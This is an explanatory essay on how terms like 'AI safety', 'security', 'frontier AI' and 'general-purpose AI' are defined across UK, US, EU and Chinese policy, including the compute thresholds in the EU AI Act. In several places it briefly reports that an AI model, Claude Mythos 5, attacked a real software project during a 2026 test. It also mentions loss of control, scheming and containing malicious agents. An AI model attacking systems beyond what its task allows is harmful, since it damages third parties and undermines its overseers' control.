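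Concern about extinction and concern about present harms can lead to conflicting policies, even when neither distracts from the other. A commenter on *More evidence x-risk amplifies action against current AI*, a post about a much smaller survey with similar results, pointed out that many analysts worried about extinction used to want only a few companies to build advanced AI, so that those companies would be less tempted to race. For someone worried about present harms, that concentration of power is part of the problem.

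### Two texts that call different things safe

Victor Zhenyi Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, argued that AI safety is a boundary object, and compared two American policy texts to show how far its meanings diverge. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) calls for "safe and effective" systems. Wang reads this as keeping unintended harm, including discrimination, to an acceptable level in normal use, through measures such as independent audits and limits on the use of data. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed after Wang wrote about it, was mainly meant to stop certain AI models from causing mass casualties or enormous financial damage. Its supporters were partly concerned about malicious people using a model in ways its developer never intended.

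A system could therefore pass one and fail the other. A program that ranks job applicants and marks women down fails the *Blueprint*, but SB 1047 would have allowed it because it can't cause mass casualties. A large model that auditors have found to be fair and reliable in ordinary use might satisfy the *Blueprint* even if it could help a terrorist attack a power grid, which is the kind of harm SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

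Wang cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as a text that communities with different ideas of safety shaped together. The order dealt with civil rights, disruption to jobs, biosecurity and foreign actors who train models. It partly passes the tests drawn from the Berkeley museum, because the groups had their own precise versions of safety and the order put their concerns into one programme of government work. But Wang describes no shared procedure comparable to Grinnell's labels that would let a civil rights auditor use a biosecurity tester's results. The order may have been closer to a list to which each group added its own items.

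Wang also gives an example of a disagreement that the word "safety" obscures. US export controls on advanced chips are mostly about competition with China. People who fear that China will "win" an AI race can also present the controls as a safety measure, because they limit who can build the most capable systems. But rising tension with China may increase existential risk as much as reduce it, and Wang argues that calling everything "safety" hides this trade-off. Wang called safety a boundary object to reopen such arguments, whereas Star and Griesemer had used the idea to explain how people carried on working without settling them.

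### Facts, values and money

Part of the dispute is about facts. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) claimed that none of the conditions for a catastrophe, such as strategic misalignment, had appeared. That claim is now much harder to defend, because Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test in 2026, although it was pursuing a goal its testers had set. Such evidence should change how much people worry, but it needn't change what they call "safety". Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely can accept Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition and spend nearly the whole budget on preventing catastrophe, while someone who thinks it unlikely may still want a separate name for that work.

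The disagreement is also about values. Tegmark's remark treats humanity as a whole, and from that perspective a harm to one group can never compare with human extinction. Harris took the perspective of one person, asking of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, "is that not existential for her?" Wang sums up the challenge as "safety for whom?", which two people could answer differently even if they agreed on every probability.

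People with different values often work in the same field, and medicine covers both rare epidemics and back pain. The boundary of AI safety is worth fighting over mainly because the name brings attention, funding and influence. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say they care about the boundary because it affects whom researchers read and work with and which experts politicians consult, and that they aren't interested in terminology for its own sake. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's later study of 3,550 papers, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), describes the conflict between AI safety and AI ethics as a struggle over scarce resources, such as public attention and funding, that grows out of different views of the risks. If each side had secure funding and its own seat at every summit, much of the dispute over the term would probably fade.

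Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that under "compartmentalized coexistence", in which one group handles fairness and the other handles alignment, problems that belong to both can be neglected. They would rather the two groups worked on shared problems, such as transparency and weak governance, while openly stating their disagreements. The toxicity filter that penalises African American English is a good candidate for this, since one group built the filter and the other found the fault.

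## Why did governments replace "safety" with "security"?

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during the first AI Safety Summit, to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute. That June the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The American name doesn't contain the word "security", but the word appears throughout the centre's list of tasks.

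### The British institute

The UK government's press release announcing the change, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, describes a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, and a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

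Kyle also insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that the focus had been on security "from the start". A good deal of evidence supports this. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle listed "how AI could undermine human control" among the institute's subjects and said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. This is what worried the people who had wanted to reserve "AI safety" for catastrophes. The UK government advertised the first grants under the new name, a £5 million fund, as research critical to national security, but the trade association techUK (2025) described alignment and human control as research priorities for the institute. The institute's 2026 study of "alignment failures" in Claude Mythos 5 also appeared under the new name.

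The institute has also expanded, to more than 100 technical staff, and has tested more than 30 models, according to DSIT (2026), then its parent department, which still described its work as "AI safety and security research". The announcement of the new name gave no budget, but the AI Security Institute now lists more than £15 million in grant funding. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of testing, Greenberg reports in *AI Security Institute Reveals Capabilities of Advanced AI*, so some of that work began under the old name. The AI Security Institute also features a study of how chatbots persuade people, a topic not closely related to weapons or hacking. The institute has since moved to the Cabinet Office, and it has not been a regulator under either name. Kyle told the Munich audience that its testing was not a barrier to market access, and Taylor (2026) reports in *The UK's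 AI Security Institute* that it is in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

The clearest change was the institute's promise to leave out work on bias. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that other programmes in the department were dealing with bias, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on discrimination. Star's warning about cases "not elsewhere classified" partly applies here. Work on bias still had a place in the department, but outside the best-known public body working on AI risk. Researchers who wanted the government to treat discrimination as a safety problem could no longer cite the institute's name in support.

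Kyle justified the new name by saying that it matched what most people would expect such an institute to do, and that businesses would adopt AI only if they trusted it. Others saw the change as a retreat. *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* notes that the renaming followed controversy over signs that the government was losing interest in AI safety, and over its refusal, along with the United States, to sign an international agreement on AI. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute objects instead to the defence partnership, which it sees as a turn towards using advanced AI in the military and national security services. It warns that the models have cyber vulnerabilities that could themselves threaten national security. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which signed a cooperation agreement with the government that day,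 said the company would continue to work closely with the institute.

### The American centre

The American change went further. The old institute's mandate had extended well beyond security. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) uses the word "safety" only in the institute's former name. The renamed centre would still test models under voluntary agreements with their developers, but would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also assess the AI systems of America's adversaries, track international competition, and represent the country against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

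The list omits loss of human control, which Kyle had kept. The nearest item is "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI systems. A researcher who worries about scheming would want to look for it in American models too. The centre could do so under its remit to evaluate national security risks, but the statement doesn't call for it.

Lutnick's reasons were more openly political than Kyle's. He said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He then promised that AI systems would remain secure to "our national security standards". Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece the next day, called this language somewhat contradictory. Lutnick's statement makes more sense as a complaint about who had been setting the standards. He and Kyle were also both distancing their institutes from disputes over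 speech.

Observers disagreed about whether the change was mostly one of name. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) likewise reports that the centre would still evaluate safety and vulnerabilities, though with more attention to the potential of commercial AI. A month later Carvao argued that the new name marked a move from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. The task list supports Carvao on priorities, but how much of the old work survived is unclear, because the department gave no figures for staff or money and the centre stayed inside the same agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

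### Accidents and attackers

Engineers distinguished safety from security long before either government changed a name. Safety usually means preventing unintended harm, and security means resisting deliberate attack. In aviation, maintenance standards are a safety measure, while passenger screening and locked cockpit doors are security measures.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, explain the difference between safety and security with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a number calculated from the text. Bob repeats the calculation, and if his number differs from hers, he knows something went wrong. The checksum doesn't help against Eve, who alters the message on purpose and calculates a new checksum to match. For Bob to detect Eve's change, Alice needs to attach a code calculated with a secret key that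 only she and Bob have.

The mathematics differs too. A failure that happens by accident once in a million uses may be tolerable, but an attacker who discovers it can cause it every time. As Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, explain, people working on safety usually try to minimise the average loss, while people working on security prepare for the worst case. If θ stands for the system's settings, *x* for the situations it meets in ordinary use, *a* for an attack and *L* for the resulting loss, the two aims are roughly:

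- Safety: choose θ to minimise E[*L*(θ, *x*)], the expected loss in ordinary use.
- Security: choose θ to minimise max *L*(θ, *a*), the largest loss that any attack can cause.

This explains some arguments where people misunderstand each other. Suppose somebody tricks a chatbot into giving bomb instructions that are too naive to work. One person says no harm was done, while another says the guardrail failed and the same trick will work on a more knowledgeable model. Qi and colleagues think institutions can also overlook one of the two aims. American regulators already required medical device makers to manage safety risks, but in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity.

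The British institute's new name doesn't follow this distinction. Lin and colleagues place the long-term danger of misaligned AI under safety because nobody intends the harm, so by their definition the institute does safety research under a security name. Their test is also harder to apply when a model can act for itself. Nobody hacked Claude Mythos 5, so its attack on the software project counts as a safety failure, even though it was a deliberate attack from the maintainer's point of view.

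Fraud doesn't fit well either with Qi and colleagues' account, in which security protects the AI system from hostile outsiders. A criminal who uses a deepfake to imitate a bank official isn't attacking the AI system. Kyle, who used a $25 million theft of this kind as an example, meant the security of the public and the state.

### Two readings of "AI security"

"AI security" is also a loose term. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), a field-wide agenda published in July, notes that it can refer to protecting AI systems from cyber threats or to the implications of advanced AI for national security. A company could keep its model from being stolen and still endanger national security by selling it to people who use it to plan attacks.

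Gekker and colleagues mainly use the first, in a broad form. Early work on AI security dealt with inputs that fool image classifiers and with poisoned training data. Gekker and colleagues' definition covers the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), tests of whether models make cyber-attacks more likely, AI tools for defenders, and methods for containing "potentially malicious AI agents". The last item treats the model itself as a possible insider threat, so a researcher concerned with AI takeover could do the same work and call it safety.

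The paper largely sets aside national security strategy, but the 14 participants in its expert workshop rated a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important priority. This is less inconsistent than it sounds, since weights that cost billions of dollars to develop are a natural target for intelligence services. Participants ranked a standard vocabulary ninth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance. Some co-authors disclose that they work for companies that sell security testing or monitoring, which is a reason for caution about the paper's recommendations on audits but hardly affects its point about words.

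### When one word means both

Chinese technical writing usually translates both "safety" and "security" as *anquan*, so a Chinese reader might not notice that the British institute had changed its name. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) opens with this example and proposes a separate word, *anbao*, for security.

According to Zhao, a computer scientist at Wuhan University, Chinese engineers' forms, standards and review checklists have no settled place to record the difference between safety and security, even if the engineers themselves are aware of it. Suppose the makers of a self-driving car argue that it can handle every hazard they have identified. An attacker could defeat this argument by installing a software update that changes how the car perceives the road. If the review documents call everything an *anquan* problem, reviewers may check only the list of hazards and never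 ask how the car verifies its updates. Zhao draws here on Star's later work with Geoffrey Bowker on how classifications shape what an organisation can see. Because *anquan* is already fixed in the titles of Chinese laws and standards, Zhao would keep the official names and put the new term beside them.

The Russian word *bezopasnost* also covers both safety and security. Qi and colleagues point out that this mattered in nuclear diplomacy. Negotiators had to specify which they meant because the United States was often more willing to share safety techniques than security techniques, which could reveal weaknesses in its own systems.

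An agreement on "AI safety" could run into the same difficulty. A British minister might present it at home as covering accidents and loss of control, while the Chinese text, using *anquan*, would also cover defence against attackers and foreign interference. Both governments could sign in good faith. Qi and colleagues describe such misunderstandings as a risk, not as something they had observed in AI negotiations. The nuclear case suggests that the ambiguity does little harm while governments are only stating principles, but becomes a problem when they have to decide what to hand over.

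### Mapping the official vocabulary

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, make a stronger claim, that the European Union, the United States and China govern different things under the same words. They collected official texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative, and moved a window of 15 words along each text to see which terms occurred together. They then scored each pair:

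NPMI = ln[*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))] / −ln *p*(*x*, *y*)

Here *p*(*x*, *y*) is the share of windows that contain both words, and *p*(*x*) and *p*(*y*) are the shares that contain each. A score of 0 means the words appear together as often as chance would predict, and a score of 1 means they always appear together. Guo and Zhang built a network from the higher-scoring pairs and looked for its most connected terms.

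| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with the most links | High risk | Risk | *Anquan* |
| Closest to "safety" or *anquan* | Health (0.52), security (0.32) | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | Stability (0.24), evaluation (0.23) |
| Best linked to other well-linked terms | Conformity assessment | Education | Generated content |

They conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as infrastructure to keep stable. They call this "structural incommensurability" and argue that technical adjustments can't overcome it.

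Guo and Zhang acknowledge that official texts may differ from what officials do, that they covered only three jurisdictions, and that the vocabulary may change. The vocabulary had already changed in Washington, where President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

Some of the links are also better supported than others. If the window moves one word at a time, each use of a word falls into 15 windows. "Health" appears in 975 windows of the European texts, or about 65 uses, and most of those windows also contain "safety". "Robustness" and "reliability" appear in only 15 windows each, the number a single use would produce. The finding that Americans think of safety as an engineering property may therefore rest on a sentence or two. "Harm" appears in 657 windows of the American texts and is also linked to "safety", though less exclusively (0.18).

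The comparison with China has a further problem, because *anquan* means both safety and security. Some of the words that appear near it, such as "threat", might appear near "security" in an English text. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the difference comes from China's idea of AI safety and how much from Chinese having one word where English has two. Guo and Zhang could test this by merging "safety" and "security" in the English texts and counting again.

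## Where did the term "frontier AI" come from, and why did critics reject it?

The British institute that dropped "safety" from its name in 2025 had already changed its name twice. It began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million of government money. A foundation model is trained on broad data, and developers can adapt it to many tasks. On 7 September the taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute. The "frontier" name lasted about eight weeks, but by the end of the year ministers, AI companies and academics were all using the term "frontier AI", though not all in the same sense.

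### The phrase before 2023

Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science, searched for the origins of the term "frontier AI" in *Frontier AI* (Making Science Public, 2023). She started with the Oxford English Dictionary, where the adjective "frontier" means at the cutting edge of research or technology. The word is complimentary in this sense, and one of the dictionary's examples, from 1955, applies it to guided missiles.

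The earliest uses of "frontier AI" that Nerlich found in the news database Nexis date from about 2018, and many are in Chinese sources. In March 2018, China Daily reported the science minister's plan to train experts for "key and frontier AI-related science issues". A month later, CIO Magazine wrote that China was leading the way on "frontier AI research such as deep learning". The academic database Scopus had only nine articles containing the phrase. The earliest, from 2019, was by Chinese researchers writing about AI in medicine.

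These uses were neutral in tone, and "frontier" described research. Nobody was yet sorting AI models into those at the frontier and those behind it. Translation may explain some of the Chinese examples, and Nerlich thought the matter needed more research.

### Five definitions in six months

In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues) proposed testing AI models for dangerous abilities such as deceiving people or helping to acquire weapons. It "loosely" defined the frontier as models "close to, or exceeding, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models". A frontier model also had to differ from other models in its scale, design or mix of abilities. A diagram in the paper showed developers pushing the frontier outward, towards points where a model could pose extreme risks, so a model could be at the frontier without being dangerous.

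In *Frontier AI Regulation*, published on 6 July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Their examples of such capabilities included letting a non-expert design a biological weapon and evading human control. They chose the word "could" because they wanted developers to assess a model's risks before anyone knew what it was able to do. They avoided the term "general-purpose AI" because the EU was already using it in its AI Act.

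Some of the paper's 24 authors would have preferred to define frontier development as any development that aims at new and broad capabilities. A regulator could apply that definition without first judging how dangerous a model was likely to be. The paper reports this disagreement and says that its own definition was too imprecise for a law.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, on 26 July. Its definition of "frontier model" covered large models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" and didn't mention danger. Read literally, it excluded every existing model, since none could exceed the best of them.

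The British government used both kinds of definition. UKTN (2023) reported that in September the government described frontier models as having potential dangers "sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security". The wording matches a blog post that Anderljung and two colleagues had written in July for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) gave "potentially significant frontier risks" as the reason for its new name. But the government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a guide to the meeting at Bletchley Park that November, defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models".

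The word "frontier" also let the government accept a broad meaning of "AI safety" while holding a summit mostly about a narrower one. The guide defined "AI safety" as preventing many kinds of harm, including psychological and economic harm to individuals. But the summit would concentrate on misuse, such as AI-assisted biological or cyber attacks, and on loss of control, because these harms were most likely to appear at the frontier. The government left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to other bodies, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, and to each country's own policies.

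### Did OpenAI coin it?

When the government published the summit's agenda in October, Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science and technology studies at University College London, wrote on social media that OpenAI had coined "frontier AI". The AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh asked for a source and said the first proper definition he could find was in the July paper, which had a few co-authors from OpenAI "but predominantly others".

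Stilgoe was wrong about the phrase, which was in print five years earlier. OpenAI probably wasn't the first to apply it to a class of models either. Ten of the 21 authors of the May paper worked at Google DeepMind and only two at OpenAI. (Paul Christiano and Iason Gabriel, who had both tried to pin down "alignment", were also among the authors.)

The claim has some basis, though. The July paper's abstract refers to "what we term 'frontier AI'", which sounds like a coinage, and OpenAI put the paper on its own website. Four of its authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation. Two of them, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, were among the three people credited with writing, research and convening as well as setting the paper's direction. OpenAI's staff therefore played a large part in the definition based on danger, which the government then borrowed through a research centre.

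### When a model leaves the frontier

The 2023 definitions use "frontier AI" in two senses. In the relative sense, frontier models are the most advanced at a given time. In the absolute sense, they are models capable enough to be dangerous, regardless of what other models are available.

GPT-4 was a frontier model on the relative reading when OpenAI released it in March 2023. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that it would presumably stop being one if OpenAI released a much more powerful GPT-5. OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and better models, so GPT-4 stopped being a frontier model long ago.

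It is less clear whether GPT-4 counts as frontier AI on the absolute reading. Anderljung and colleagues thought that the models then on the market did not yet seem to have the dangerous capabilities they meant, but that regulators should assume the next generation might. They also warned that people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release, such as training it further or connecting it to other software. If someone got seriously dangerous help from GPT-4 in this way, it would count as frontier AI even years after it stopped being among the best models.

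The difference is easier to see with an invented model that can teach an amateur to make a biological weapon:

| Model | Frontier AI on the relative reading? | Frontier AI on the absolute reading? |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon-capable model, on release | Yes, if it is among the best | Yes |
| The same model three years later | No | Yes, unless defences have improved |
| A cheap imitation released three years later | No, and it never was | Yes, unless defences have improved |

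The condition about defences comes from Anderljung and colleagues, who count a capability as dangerous only if it significantly adds to the harm people could do without the model. A model could therefore stop meeting their definition because vaccines got better, even if the model hadn't changed.

Under the relative reading there will always be a few frontier models, while under the absolute reading there might be none, as was perhaps the case in July 2023, or hundreds. A rule based on the relative reading would stop applying to the invented model just as cheap imitations made its dangerous skill widely available. An absolute rule would cover the imitations too, but someone would have to find out which models were dangerous.

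In 2023 people could easily overlook this difference, because the models most likely to be the first dangerous ones were also the next ones from the leading companies. The two readings covered the same models but meant different things, rather like the collectors' and biologists' maps of California at the Berkeley museum, which had the same outline but different contents. The readings stop covering the same models once older or cheaper models become capable enough to worry about.

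The summit's definition can even be read in two ways. If "today's most advanced models" means those of October 2023, the bar is fixed, and a mediocre model of 2026 may clear it. If "today" means the day someone reads the definition, the bar keeps rising. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, an academic article, uses a later version that leaves out "today's" and is credited to the government's papers for the 2024 Seoul summit.

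### A word that plays well in Washington

*What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* advises people who worry about extreme risks from AI and want to talk to policymakers. It compares six terms by whether they describe the right systems and whether they have "unnecessarily negative connotations" for the audience. "Superintelligence" sounds like science fiction to many people, and so does "artificial general intelligence", which some also regard as marketing hype. "Powerful AI" might make the technology sound attractive and encourage a race.

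"Frontier" does well on the second test. The post cites evidence that the word is well received in Washington, at least among Democrats, such as the proposed Endless Frontier Act and John F. Kennedy's "New Frontier". The word may also suggest discovery and innovation, which the post assumes is partly why the companies chose it for their forum. But one person associated it with American expansion and colonialism, and using it might make people seem more sympathetic to industry than they are.

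This is direct evidence that people in the field weighed the word's connotations as well as its meaning. It is weaker evidence about how the term arose, because the post appeared after the July paper and the forum's launch, and by default it recommended the duller "advanced AI". One expert who commented on a draft reported using "frontier model" sometimes, "especially since the announcement of the Frontier Model Forum". That suggests the companies helped spread the term even though they hadn't invented it.

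### Whose agenda?

Stilgoe's larger complaint was that the government had "let the AI industry set the agenda" and that most of the risks under discussion were imaginary. He wanted to discuss people's actual hopes and fears about AI, and the day before the summit he took part in a fringe event on subjects such as policing, workers' rights and the climate. As the summit closed, the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee likewise called for the same urgency on near-term problems as on "frontier" risks.

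Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues instead criticised the summit and similar initiatives for weak measures. They argued that officials had described frontier AI as a turning point for humanity but then produced voluntary commitments, non-binding codes and "light-touch" safety institutes. They also objected that much of the discussion was about testing models before release, which doesn't address who decides what to build and who benefits. Their complaint about weak measures is hard to reconcile with Stilgoe's objection, because weak measures would matter little if the risks were imaginary.

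One reply is that industry was far from the only group involved. The UK government reported consulting universities, charities and small businesses as well as frontier AI companies, and organisations such as the Royal Society and the British Academy hosted four official events before the summit. But the summit itself had room for only about 100 people, and the government had chosen its scope before those events. Consultation at that stage could add concerns to the discussion but was unlikely to change its subject.

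UKTN's *The AI Safety Summit was a success* (2023) offers another reply, that people should take warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at their word. This argument is stronger for Hinton than for Altman, whose company would gain or lose from any resulting rules. Even a sincere warning can also serve the interests of the person who gives it. Anderljung and colleagues were more candid about this problem, writing that regulators need expertise from the frontier, which private companies often occupy, and that the resulting rules may therefore favour industry. They added that their own proposal to license developers could concentrate power in the companies that got licences.

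Stilgoe softened his criticism somewhat after the summit. The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks* quotes him as "pleasantly surprised" that the declaration signed there covered a much broader range of risks. The description of those risks as mostly imaginary has also become harder to defend since Claude Mythos 5's attack on a real software project. But criticism of who chose the subject can be fair even if the subject turns out to matter.

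### Settlers and gold miners

Other critics objected to the word "frontier" itself. Helfrich, in *The harms of terminology* (AI and Ethics, 2024), called on people to reject "so-called 'frontier AI'". Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier criticized the metaphor in *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (Schneier on Security, 2024).

Sanders and Schneier start with Frederick Jackson Turner, who argued in 1893 that the settlement of the West explained American history. Later historians, especially from the 1980s, showed how settlers had used the idea of an empty frontier to justify taking land from the people who lived there. Sanders and Schneier call this a "permission structure", a way of making exploitation seem acceptable. For example, gold miners in 1840s California trespassed on public land and were still allowed to claim the minerals they found. Sanders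 and Schneier see a parallel in AI companies that train models on copyrighted work before the courts have ruled on it. They also see one in the treatment of Kenyan workers who earned little more than a dollar an hour processing data for OpenAI, including graphically violent material.

Sanders and Schneier's history is sound, but it is only loosely linked to the term. They write that internet companies had been pushing at the rules in this way since the dot-com boom, long before ministers took up "frontier AI". They also say the phrase has been used for the models behind chatbots since 2018, but the examples Nerlich found from that year are about research. The metaphor hasn't always served the powerful, either. Sanders and Schneier themselves mention that the internet's most important civil liberties group is called the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

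The policy papers of 2023 also used the word to ask for restrictions. Nerlich noticed that "frontier", once a word for what explorers set out to cross, had come to mean "danger ahead". She compared the term to the duck-rabbit drawing, since a listener can hear either pioneering technology or a threat. The term may have suited so many people because a company can use it to advertise a product and a regulator can use it to explain why the same product needs testing. The criticism that the word flatters developers is stronger than the one about empire, because "dangerous model" would have made the regulator's point without flattering the company.

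### What the frontier leaves out

A term for the most capable models also directs attention to the few companies that can afford to build them. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) expected only a few companies to build frontier models, with open-source models improving but remaining less capable. Weaker models can still do harm, and *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* points out that a larger and more varied group of people will have access to them.

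The definition of frontier AI used by Anderljung and colleagues also leaves out specialised systems. They describe an experiment in which researchers told a drug-discovery program to look for the most toxic molecules it could find. It identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new compounds that it predicted would be at least as deadly. The program isn't frontier AI under their definition because it is not a foundation model.

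"Frontier AI Regulation" leaves out a program built to find poisons because its developer intends the harm or can foresee it, so more targeted laws can deal with that developer. The paper proposes special rules for foundation models because one might acquire a similar ability without its developer noticing. The narrow scope also spares small companies and university laboratories the cost of complying. The paper describes frontier regulation as one part of a wider policy and says governments should urgently address the harms of current systems too. The summit's organisers, by contrast, allowed some dangerous specialised systems within their scope.

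These are good reasons for a narrow law, but only if somebody also deals with what the law leaves out. The critics doubted that anyone would after ministers had held their summit and founded their institute.

### The word in 2026

The term remains in use despite the criticism. Britain's AI Security Institute uses it in the title of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Even Sanders and Schneier wrote of "modern frontier AI models" in the essay that attacked the phrase. Seth Lazar, a critic of the main technical approach to AI safety, used "frontier" in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Lazar defended thinking ahead about such systems against the charge that it feeds hype and distracts from present harms, as long as the speculation stays close to what people already know about AI and society.

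The relative reading is now common in policy writing and the press. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, defines frontier models as the most advanced and capable models at a given time. When more than a thousand people who work on frontier AI signed an open letter in the summer of 2026, Deseret News (2026) explained the term as "cutting-edge artificial intelligence". The signatories asked for the option to slow development, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that "frontier" is a slogan for uncontrolled AI.

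Some of the critics' concerns are now common advice, although it is hard to show that the critics caused this. Sexton wants governments to manage the risks of both frontier and non-frontier AI, and wants definitions based on what models can do rather than only on the amount of computing used to train them. The objection to the word "frontier" has had less effect. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* mentions in one sentence that Helfrich has criticised the term, but continues to use it.

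## What happens when a law has to define "frontier" or "general-purpose" AI?

A think tank can define frontier models as the most advanced ones of the moment and let readers decide which those are, but a legislature has to be more exact because companies need to know whether the law applies to them. A legal definition also binds people who think it is wrong. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

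The EU, California and New York all apply the same kind of test, a count of the computing operations a developer uses to train a model. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a different test for the federal government, a secret one that measures how well a model can hack.

### Counting operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, written FLOP. Developers rarely count them directly. For an ordinary large language model, the usual estimate is

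*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments in the training text. The six comes from what happens to each parameter each time the model processes a token. Making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations.

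Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and this model exceeds that threshold. It falls well short of California's threshold for a frontier model, which is 10^26 operations. To cross that threshold without adding parameters, the developer would need to train the model on about 83 trillion tokens.

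The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer this formula only for some "dense" language models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, so entering the full number would give too high a figure. A developer can also estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission accepts any method that the provider judges accurate to within 30%. That margin doesn't matter for the example, but a model estimated at 1.2 × 10^25 could be on either side of the EU's threshold.

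### How Europe drew two lines

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models instead of "frontier" ones. It defines them as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition is hard to apply because nobody can say how many tasks make a wide range. The Commission concluded that it couldn't write a precise list of tasks, so it used training compute instead. Under its "indicative criterion", a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

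One of the Act's recitals says that models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general, so the Commission based the threshold on the estimated training compute of eight widely used models of roughly that size. It had first proposed 10^22, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, but its original sample included several smaller models that universities and research non-profits had trained. The Commission decided that these did not represent the models the Act was meant to cover, and raised the threshold tenfold.

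The result doesn't quite match the recital. One language model in the final sample has 3.8 billion parameters but falls below the threshold because training it took only 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has 600 million parameters but is above the threshold because its developer trained it on far more text.

The Commission allows for exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech may pass the test because it generates text, but it isn't general-purpose. A model below the threshold can be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

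The second European line sets apart general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Their providers must also evaluate and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyber-attack. A model is in this class if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This test defines the class relative to other models, as some definitions of "frontier AI" do, and is very close to the British government's definition for the Bletchley summit. The European Commission has stated that the phrase does not refer to a fixed level of capability, so the standard rises as models improve. The British definition is ambiguous on this point.

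The Act presumes that every general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meets this standard. The standard rises as the leading models improve, but the number stays the same until the Commission changes it, so a model can exceed the number without being among the most advanced. A provider whose model is over the line has to notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue, for instance with benchmark results, that the model isn't among the most advanced. The provider must supply the evidence and comply with the extra duties in the meantime. It can't argue that its safeguards exempt the model, because in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still poses a risk that somebody must manage. The Commission can also designate a model below the line if its capabilities or impact match those of the leading models.

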